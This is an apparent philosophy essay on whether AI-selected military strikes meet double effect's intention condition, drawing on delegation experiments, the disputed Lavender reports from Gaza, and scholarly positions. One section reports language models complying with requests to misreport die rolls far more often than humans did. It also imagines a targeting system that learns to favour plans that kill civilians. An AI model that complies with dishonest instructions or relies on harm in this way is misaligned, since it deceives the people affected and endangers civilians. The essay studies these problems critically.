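| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

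A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures among those who did.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. A dial lets them cheat without spelling out the lie, which probably explains much of the difference between the rules and the dial. It can't explain the fall from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected, because anyone who writes a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" has spelled out the lie. Delegating the task seems to make people a little more willing to cheat even when they have to state the lie explicitly.

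The evidence that people seek out vagueness as cover is weaker. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but about half did so whichever interface they were offered. The vague interface changed how people behaved once they had it. Participants' reports of their moral emotions showed no clear pattern. In two later experiments, after trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. In a supplementary study, though, participants who could pick an agent by its record did prefer dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

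Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported in 2019 that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves, apparently because programming made the immediate selfish gain less vivid. In a 2022 experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, groups that had to prevent a shared loss did better when their members delegated to artificial agents. Writing a policy in advance can lead people to behave better if they have to think about what the policy will do.

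Participants in a further experiment wrote their instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that participants requested more cheating from machines than from humans. Some instructions were tactfully vague. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

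The bigger difference was in how often the agents complied. When the instructions called for full cheating, three of the four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth, Llama 3.3, 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions in this task and a similar one about tax, even though refusing lost them money. In the tax task, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time. The four models are out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the result suggests that a commander who replaces a staff officer with a system loses someone who might object when her order is vague because she hopes not to hear about the means.

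Flatly forbidding the models to misreport the die rolls reduced their compliance with dishonest requests more reliably than telling them in general terms that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The ban worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. For the targeting system, the comparable difference would be between an order to respect civilians and an order never to choose a plan because it kills them.

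### Does a vague goal remove the intention?

Delegating the report in the die game doesn't keep a person from intending to cheat. The only way to earn more than an honest report would pay is to report a false number, so someone who sets the dial to "maximize profit" is counting on false reports just as much as someone who writes them into a rule. If false reports earned nothing extra, he would have no reason to choose that setting. By Bennett's test, he intends to cheat as a means, even though the dial lets him avoid saying so.

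The commander's vague order is different because there are acceptable ways to silence a radar, such as bombing it, and she can sincerely expect the system to choose one of them. So a goal's vagueness doesn't by itself show whether the person who set it has avoided intending harm. That depends on which means they thought could achieve the goal. The participant with the dial knew of only one. A general who orders a system to make an enemy town surrender by morning, when no military targets remain there, is in a similar position, even if his order doesn't specify a means.

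Cheating strangers out of a few cents is also very different from killing them. The participants had no training, no superior officer and no court martial to fear, and the die-roll version had no obvious victim. Officers may be far more scrupulous than online volunteers, or war may weaken their scruples faster, and these experiments don't show which. They do give some reason to think that the wording of an interface can affect what people are willing to ask for.

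### Choosing not to know

A commander might suspect something is wrong with Plan B and decide not to find out what. Many people avoid unwelcome information in laboratory experiments. *Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, found that about 40% of participants passed up easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common in these experiments than in those where everyone got the information.

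The law calls the most blatant form of this "wilful blindness". In Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), the United States Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that some fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The law can then treat him as if he knew. Running a risk, or not knowing something he should have known, is not enough.

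Wilful blindness lets us treat a commander as if she knew what she avoided learning. But under double effect, knowing that an act will cause deaths is not the same as intending them. The tactical bomber knows that civilians will die but does not intend their deaths. So wilful blindness alone would not show that a commander intended the technicians' deaths. A commander does intend them if she knows why Plan B ranks first and still prefers it for its better chance of success. The question is whether we may say the same of a commander who made sure she didn't know why.

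Suppose her screen shows what each plan hits and its chance of success. An aide offers to find out why hitting the block helps, and she tells him not to bother. If she would go ahead whatever he found, she already has a conditional intention to use the deaths, like a design team that leaves the matter to its formula. Her refusal only keeps her from learning the reason, so she fails the condition.

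Perhaps, however, she would feel bound to cancel Plan B if she knew, and stays ignorant so that she won't have to. One could say in her defence that she doesn't intend the deaths, because she would never approve a plan that she knew relied on them. But we can apply Bennett's test to her suspicions. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that Plan B's extra 0.20 comes from killing people in the block, and 20% likely that it comes from something innocent, such as destroying a store of spare parts. If the deaths contributed nothing, she would expect Plan B to work with a chance of

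0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.74

With five expected deaths at 0.02 each, Plan B would then score 0.64, less than Plan A's 0.66. If she gives deaths the same weight as the formula, she prefers Plan B only because she thinks the deaths will probably help, and it seems right to say that she intends to benefit from them, even though she has kept the details from herself.

If her suspicion is 50%, the answer changes. She would expect a chance of 0.80 without any help from the deaths, compared with 0.70 for Plan B, so she would still choose it over Plan B, hoping for the innocent explanation. The two plans are equal when her suspicion is 70%. That figure depends on the formula's weight and applies only to this example, but the pattern fits the Court's requirement of a *high* probability. Below 70%, she is reckless and may well be culpable, but it is much less clear that she relies on the deaths.

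She could also arrange, long before any particular strike, not to know the system's reasons, by buying one that gives none or asking for a screen that leaves them out. Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. An army that turns down a free record of why each plan ranked first ought to have a better reason than sparing the operator distress.

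### Lavender

The best-known allegations that an army has used a machine to reduce human judgement concern Israel's war in Gaza, and the army disputes the most important of them. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an AI system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers had general approval to adopt its lists without having to check why it had picked someone. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

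If those figures applied to the whole list, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of them would have been mistakes. But 37,000 is the number of people the system marked, not the number the army attacked, and the 20-second figure comes from a single source.

The sources also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. In the first weeks, they said, the army allowed killing 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant (Dawn, *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians*, 2024). For some senior commanders, it reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

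The Israeli army (IDF) replied in a statement to *The Guardian* that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Its rules require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

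The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The army could also have a rule that analysts must check each name even if officers spent 20 seconds on each check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

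The civilian limits have more support than the approval times. In December 2024 the *New York Times* published its own investigation, which found that an order issued straight after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers strike targets where up to 20 civilians might die, according to Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The Jerusalem Post reported from the same investigation that officers could previously risk five, and on rare occasions ten. A senior officer told the *Times* that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake. This doesn't strictly contradict the army's claim to assess every strike, because officers can have a limit on what they may approve and still have a duty to weigh each case below it. The two sides disagree about whether officers did so.

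The argument revived in September 2026 with Abraham and Szor's film *NAZA* (2026), named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. The film draws on 24 anonymous members of the military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), and its makers call the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act". The army answered that highly trained people, not AI, make its targeting decisions, The Jerusalem Post reported in *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

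The Lavender allegations don't support calling the family deaths "intentional" in the sense that double effect uses. Abraham's sources said that the army attacked men at home, usually at night with their families there, because they were easiest to find there, and that a system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked when they came in. On that account, the family's deaths didn't help to kill the man, since the strike would have gone ahead and worked just as well if his wife and children had been away. Their deaths were a side effect, and the objection to the strikes, if the account is true, is that the harm was grossly disproportionate and that the army took too little care to reduce it. Double effect also requires proportionality and care, and violating those conditions can be as serious as violating the intention condition. The case of a man whom the system wrongly marked is different, because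 the officer did intend to kill him, but in the belief that he was a militant.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start, a charge Israel denies, and that AI let the army break it into thousands of separate strikes that each looked legally defensible. He cites a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, in which the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, heard that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and asked why it was not 5,000. Told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets." About a month later, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

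If Ben Daniel is right, the leaders resemble the chair with her hand-picked committee, and the officers' honest approval of their own strikes did not make the purpose behind them innocent. But a remark that a newspaper reported later is weak evidence of the purpose of an entire air campaign, and he treats as settled a question that the army and its critics still dispute.

The army's defence also differs from ordinary agency laundering. Facebook pointed to its algorithm, whereas the army says people decided and plays down the software's role. If Abraham's sources are telling the truth, that defence puts the approving officers in Elish's crumple zone, because they would be answerable for judgements they had 20 seconds to make. The army's logs could show how long approvals took and how often officers rejected a name. Testing the families' case for intention would require more specific evidence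 of occasions when the army could have struck a man alone but waited until his family was with him, and of its reason for waiting.

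## Is the intention condition impossible to meet or met too easily?

Showing that an army intended a particular death requires evidence of its reasons. In the radar example, even complete evidence would reveal no one who wanted the technicians dead or counted on their deaths. Two arguments start from that fact and reach opposite conclusions.

According to the "always met" argument, the strike cannot violate the intention condition:

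1. An act violates the condition only if a relevant agent intends the harm, as an end or a means.
2. Only beings with attitudes, such as wants and plans, are relevant agents, and the system has none.
3. No human in the chain intended the technicians' deaths.
4. So the strike meets the condition, whatever the system did to choose it.

According to the "never met" argument, the strike cannot satisfy it:

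1. An act meets the condition only if whoever selects it aims at the good effect and not at the harm.
2. The system selects the strike.
3. The system has no attitudes, so it aims at nothing.
4. So the strike doesn't meet the condition, and neither does any other strike that a system selects.

The reason Plan B ranked first plays no part in either argument, so neither gives a way to distinguish it from Plan A. If the always-met argument is sound, a trained system that had learned to favour killing repair crews would meet the intention condition as long as nobody knew it had learned this. If the never-met argument is sound, Plan A fails the condition, even though a decent officer could have chosen it.

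### A prohibition and a requirement

The two arguments rest on the same view of the machine but on different readings of the condition. The always-met argument depends on reading it as a prohibition on anyone intending the harm, while the never-met argument depends on reading it as a requirement that somebody intend the good effect and not the harm. Similarly, a blank form satisfies the rule "no child may sign this" but breaks the rule "an adult must sign this".

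| Who selected the strike | Prohibition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who aims only to silence the radar | Met | Met |
| An officer who counts on the technicians' deaths | Not met | Not met |
| Nothing that has intentions | Met | Not met |

Philosophers have had little reason to separate the two readings. Frugé combines them, saying that on the usual doctrine a permissible act results from an intention to produce its good effects and not from an intention to produce its bad ones. He also assumes, for simplicity, that anyone who acts intends one or the other, and on that assumption the readings always agree.

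Some human acts also violate the assumption. Suppose a boy throws a railway switch because he likes the sound, diverting a runaway trolley away from five people and killing one man on another track. He intended neither the rescue nor the death, so he respects the prohibition on intending harm but fails the requirement to intend the good. He could hardly cite the five survivors in his defence, which suggests that the requirement matters when the agent is a person.

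The law of war contains a rule of each kind. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes both from Article 51 of the First Additional Protocol. The first is that civilians must not be the object of attack. A soldier who fires into the dark at nothing in particular obeys that rule, but he breaks the second, which bans attacks "not directed at a specific military objective". A machine's strike can meet this second requirement, because a missile can be directed at a radar without having any intentions.

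### What Aquinas and the four conditions say

Aquinas uses both readings in the same passage. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, he argues that the act is not unlawful "since one's intention is to save one's own life". Here the good intention makes the act permissible. A few lines later he prohibits a private person from intending to kill the attacker.

Scholars have disputed how much Aquinas meant to prohibit. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, discusses a 1937 study by Vicente Alonso, who concluded that Aquinas forbade willing the attacker's death as an end but not as a means. If Alonso was right, Aquinas's rule wouldn't prohibit a plan that uses people's deaths as a means. Mangan replies that Aquinas allows public officials to intend a death only for the sake of the common good. That is intending it as a means, so "intend" must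 cover means as well.

Aquinas's next article, on killing by chance, is closer to the radar strike than self-defence is. Chance deaths, which nobody intends, are not sins in themselves, but the killer is guilty if he was doing something unlawful or didn't take enough care. Aquinas gives the example of Lamech, who in a Jewish tradition killed a man he mistook for a wild animal, and blames him for carelessness. So Aquinas judges such a death by what the people involved were doing and how careful they were. He doesn't excuse it just because nobody had a bad intention, or condemn it just because nobody had a good one.

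Versions of the four-condition formulation differ on whether the agent must intend the good effect or must only not intend the bad one. Mangan's second condition requires both. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is only a prohibition, under which the agent "may not positively will the bad effect but may permit it". The nineteenth-century Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury, whom Mangan credits with the first fully modern statement of the principle, treats the two readings as equivalent. Gury writes that the agent's ultimate end must be good, "that is, the author may not intend the evil effect". He had human beings in mind, and treating the readings as equivalent causes no problem for most of what they do.

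The third condition requires only that the good effect not come about by means of the bad one. It doesn't mention intention, so it can count against Plan B even if no agent has attitudes. A 1647 treatise by the Carmelite theologians of Salamanca already condemned using a cause that achieves its good effect only through an unlawful one. However, Roughley showed with his pilot example that a purely causal rule also prohibits a raid that happens to succeed through deaths nobody had relied on. To avoid that result, the condition must depend on the role the deaths played in the choice of the act.

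### Which premise to give up

McMahan and Grisez judge each person by her own plan, so they would have to accept the always-met argument for the radar strike as it first happened. So would anyone who examines only the commander's intention. The drawback is that the commander then has a reason to prefer the system to a staff officer, who might fail the condition. Nye (2013) argues in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* that moral constraints on harming need something like double effect to escape the charge of narcissism. That charge seems fair against a version that a commander can satisfy by not intending any deaths herself while a machine selects deaths that are useful to her.

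The premise that no human intended the deaths also becomes false if the commander learns why Plan B ranked first and approves it for that reason, or if the designers foresaw such plans and decided to leave them in. The designers might answer that such cases are too rare to matter. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, discuss a similar suggestion by Talbot and colleagues that a programmer of self-driving cars might ignore a moral constraint if the situation where it matters has only a 0.01% chance of arising. They point out that a company selling 100,000 such cars has only about a 0.0045% chance of never meeting that situation. An army that uses its system for thousands of strikes is in much the same position.

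Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's functional account lets us deny that only beings with attitudes are relevant agents. But Ward and colleagues' similar test counts a thermostat as intending a warm room, and the result can depend on which variables a programmer chose. List and Pettit reject the same premise for groups. If an army's intention counts, though, we may have to call a strike impermissible because of a plan the commander couldn't examine. Colb and FitzPatrick deny the more basic premise that a violation requires anyone to intend the harm. They must then give the same verdict on McMahan's two bombers when both hit the same target.

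The argument that the condition can never be met has fewer defenders, and its premises are in tension. *Machine Intentions* reports Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that machines cannot act, because actions require intentions and machines have none. This would be a good reason to think that the system aims at nothing. But if the system can't act, it doesn't select a strike in the way an officer does, and the condition can apply only to the acts of people. Among those people, the commander does aim at a good effect. So the argument needs a machine that is enough of an agent to choose but not enough of one to have aims. Purves and colleagues' autonomous weapon comes closest, since it decides whom to attack without acting for reasons.

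Heller and Robillard would reject the premise that the system selects, because they think it only carries out rules that people set. But none of those people had a reason that concerned the technicians.

The argument that the condition is never met also rules out too much. Suppose an automatic railway switch diverts a runaway train from a crowded platform to a siding where one person is working. The engineers installed the switch to save lives, but the switch itself has no intentions. If the condition applies to whatever selects the act, the switch violates it every time, while a signalman who diverted the train to save lives would not.

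If functional aims count, by contrast, the two readings agree again. The system satisfies both readings under Plan A and neither under Plan B, because under Plan B it also aims at the technicians' deaths.

### Verdicts on the radar strike

Several writers in this table wrote about who is responsible rather than whose intention counts, so their rows extend their views to the intention condition. The last column covers the case where the commander learns why Plan B ranked first and still approves it for its better chance of success.

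| Position | Whose intention it examines | Does Plan B pass? | Does it pass if the commander knows why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately (Grisez, McMahan) | Each human's own | Yes | No |
| The designers (Robillard, Leveringhaus) | The designers' | Yes, unless they foresaw such plans and left them in | Same as before |
| The deployer (Wood, Himmelreich) | The commander's | Yes | No |
| A purpose that passes by authority (Bazargan-Forward) | That of whoever decides for others | Yes, as there is no bad purpose to pass | No, and her purpose passes to the operator's launch |
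| The organisation (Zohar, List and Pettit) | The army's | No, if what led it to the plan counts | No |
| The system, as something without reasons (Purves and colleagues) | The system's, but it has none | Yes as a prohibition, no as a requirement | Same as before |
| The system, by functional intention (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | The system's | No | No |
| A possible good intention (Colb, FitzPatrick) | Nobody's actual intention | No | No |
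| Expected harm alone (Roughley) | Nobody's | Yes, if five deaths are proportionate | Same as before |

Telling the commander changes the verdict in three rows from a pass to a failure, and would add only one figure per plan to her screen. People can therefore agree on the verdict once she knows without agreeing about machine minds, although Plan B can still pass on the designers' view, the view of the system as mindless and Roughley's view.

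Anyone who finds Plan B repellent may misjudge the rows about the army and the system. Joshua Knobe's research, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. So we may say that the army "meant" to kill the technicians because we are appalled that they died. The arithmetic is better evidence, and it shows that Plan B would not have ranked first without the advantage their deaths brought.

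### Judging both the people and the plan

One could combine the two kinds of test, so that a harm fails the intention condition if a person in the chain relies on it, as an end or a means, or if the system's plan relies on it as a means. A plan relies on a harm if the plan ranks first only because the harm raises its chance of success. Plan B relies on the harm in this sense, because without the harm's contribution its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, behind Plan A.

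A plan can benefit from deaths without relying on them. Suppose Plan E destroys the radar and a generator inside the technicians' block. Destroying the generator raises the chance of success to 0.90, and the five expected deaths raise it to 0.95. Plan E scores 0.85, or 0.80 if the deaths did not help, so it scores higher than Plan A either way. The case is like that of the tactical bomber who is pleased by the casualty figures but would have flown without them.

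The nearest precedent is Johann Frick's Decomposition Test, which Francis and Karhu discuss. It applies to procedures made up of stages, each involving the voluntary action of an agent or of a surrogate for human agency, such as a programmed machine. Under the test, adopting such a procedure is permissible only if the action at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. Frick imagines a doctor who could start an automatic process that picks ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. Each child would have a 90% chance of a cure, yet Frick thinks starting the process is wrong, because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children once they were picked.

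Francis and Karhu think it is a category mistake to ask whether a machine's behaviour is justified. In their view, we can ask whether people were right to program and deploy it, and nothing else needs justifying. They also change the example so that the doctor's button kills ten random children at once, whose bodies then provide the cure. In this version, no machine does anything unjustifiable to an already identified child, and nobody objects to using the bodies, but pressing the button seems just as wrong.

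The combined proposal survives both objections. It can apply to the human decision to launch a plan, so it doesn't require blaming the machine. It also rules out both versions of the experiment, since the cure depends either on the children's deaths or on the experiments that kill them. Francis and Karhu themselves suggest that the wrong is killing children to use their bodies, which is close to what double effect has always forbidden.

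### Does the proposal forbid too much?

Taken literally, the proposal would rule out some harms that double effect allows people to intend. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank relies on harming the crew, and hospital software that recommends an amputation relies on the loss of a leg. But Aquinas allows a soldier to intend to kill the enemy, and a surgeon intends the amputation for the patient's own good. The proposal should cover only harms that a person in the same position would be forbidden to intend.

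The proposal also allows machines to do some things that a person may not. Francis and Karhu imagine three unconscious patients with a disease that will soon kill two of them, though nobody yet knows which two. A drug would reverse the outcome, killing the one who would have lived and curing the others. Once a doctor knows which two will die, giving the drug means killing the third patient to save them. But programming a robot in advance to give it lowers each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, and Francis and Karhu think that is permissible. The proposal doesn't rule this out, because the death of the patient who would have lived does nothing to cure the other two.

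An army couldn't defend Plan B in the same way, because the technicians' work put them at higher risk than other civilians from the start, whereas the three patients had equal chances before the robot acted. So an operator who learned why Plan B ranked first in time to stop the strike couldn't justify letting it go ahead as honouring a fair bargain.

#### When nobody can detect the reliance

The harder cases involve trained systems whose reasons nobody can read. If the test depends on the system's actual reasons, a commander may violate it without any way of knowing. She would then be blameless, but the test couldn't have guided her. If it depends on her evidence about those reasons, she may have to give up a good strike because she can't rule out that the system is relying on someone's death.

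Frugé quotes a similar complaint by Judith Jarvis Thomson about double effect and human doctors. Suppose the only available doctor can't tell whether she would be giving a lethal painkiller to end the pain or to end the patient's life. Under the doctrine, she should not proceed, so the patient goes on suffering. Thomson thought that couldn't be right.

The commander is better off than Thomson's doctor, because she can check the plan without understanding the system. Another planner could estimate each plan's chance of success as if every civilian were unharmed, then see whether the system's choice still ranked first. If a model explicitly lists actions, causes and aims, a program could do this check. *The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas of Social Robots* reduces the question of whether the doctrine permits a robot's act to whether a formula is true.

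However, this check does not reveal why the system chose a plan. Plan D, the strike timed for when the technicians are at work, would pass if that were the only clear hour, whatever the system's reason for choosing it. So for systems that nobody can inspect, the part of the proposal that concerns the system is reduced to something like Colb's test of whether a permissible purpose could explain the act. The check can also miss small effects. If deaths add only 0.02 to a plan's chance of success, they can decide a close ranking, and the second planner's estimate may not be accurate enough to show it.

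#### When the system is more accurate than any human

In the imagined war used to test the idea of fair risk, the system saved 41 lives overall but put the technicians in more danger. If the army can check the plans, the proposal lets it keep the system and discard the plans that win only because civilians die. The army then doesn't have to give up those lives just to avoid any reliance on harm, which would be hard to defend. With the system, ten of the 60 expected deaths are technicians, and expected deaths among other civilians fall from 100 to 50, so the system's advantage doesn't come from killing technicians. The army would lose some successful missions by discarding those plans, and more people might die if those missions would have shortened the war.

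If the army can't check the plans at all, a strict version of the proposal does seem to forbid too much. People who accept only the weaker form of double effect, a stronger presumption against intended harm, could give relied-on deaths a higher penalty instead of ruling them out. At a penalty of 0.07, with side-effect deaths still at 0.02, Plan B would lose to Plan A. But if killing the technicians made success certain, Plan B would score 0.75 and win. (Using the higher penalty still requires somebody to find out which deaths a plan relies on, so for a wholly opaque system it could only be a rough allowance added to all of them.)
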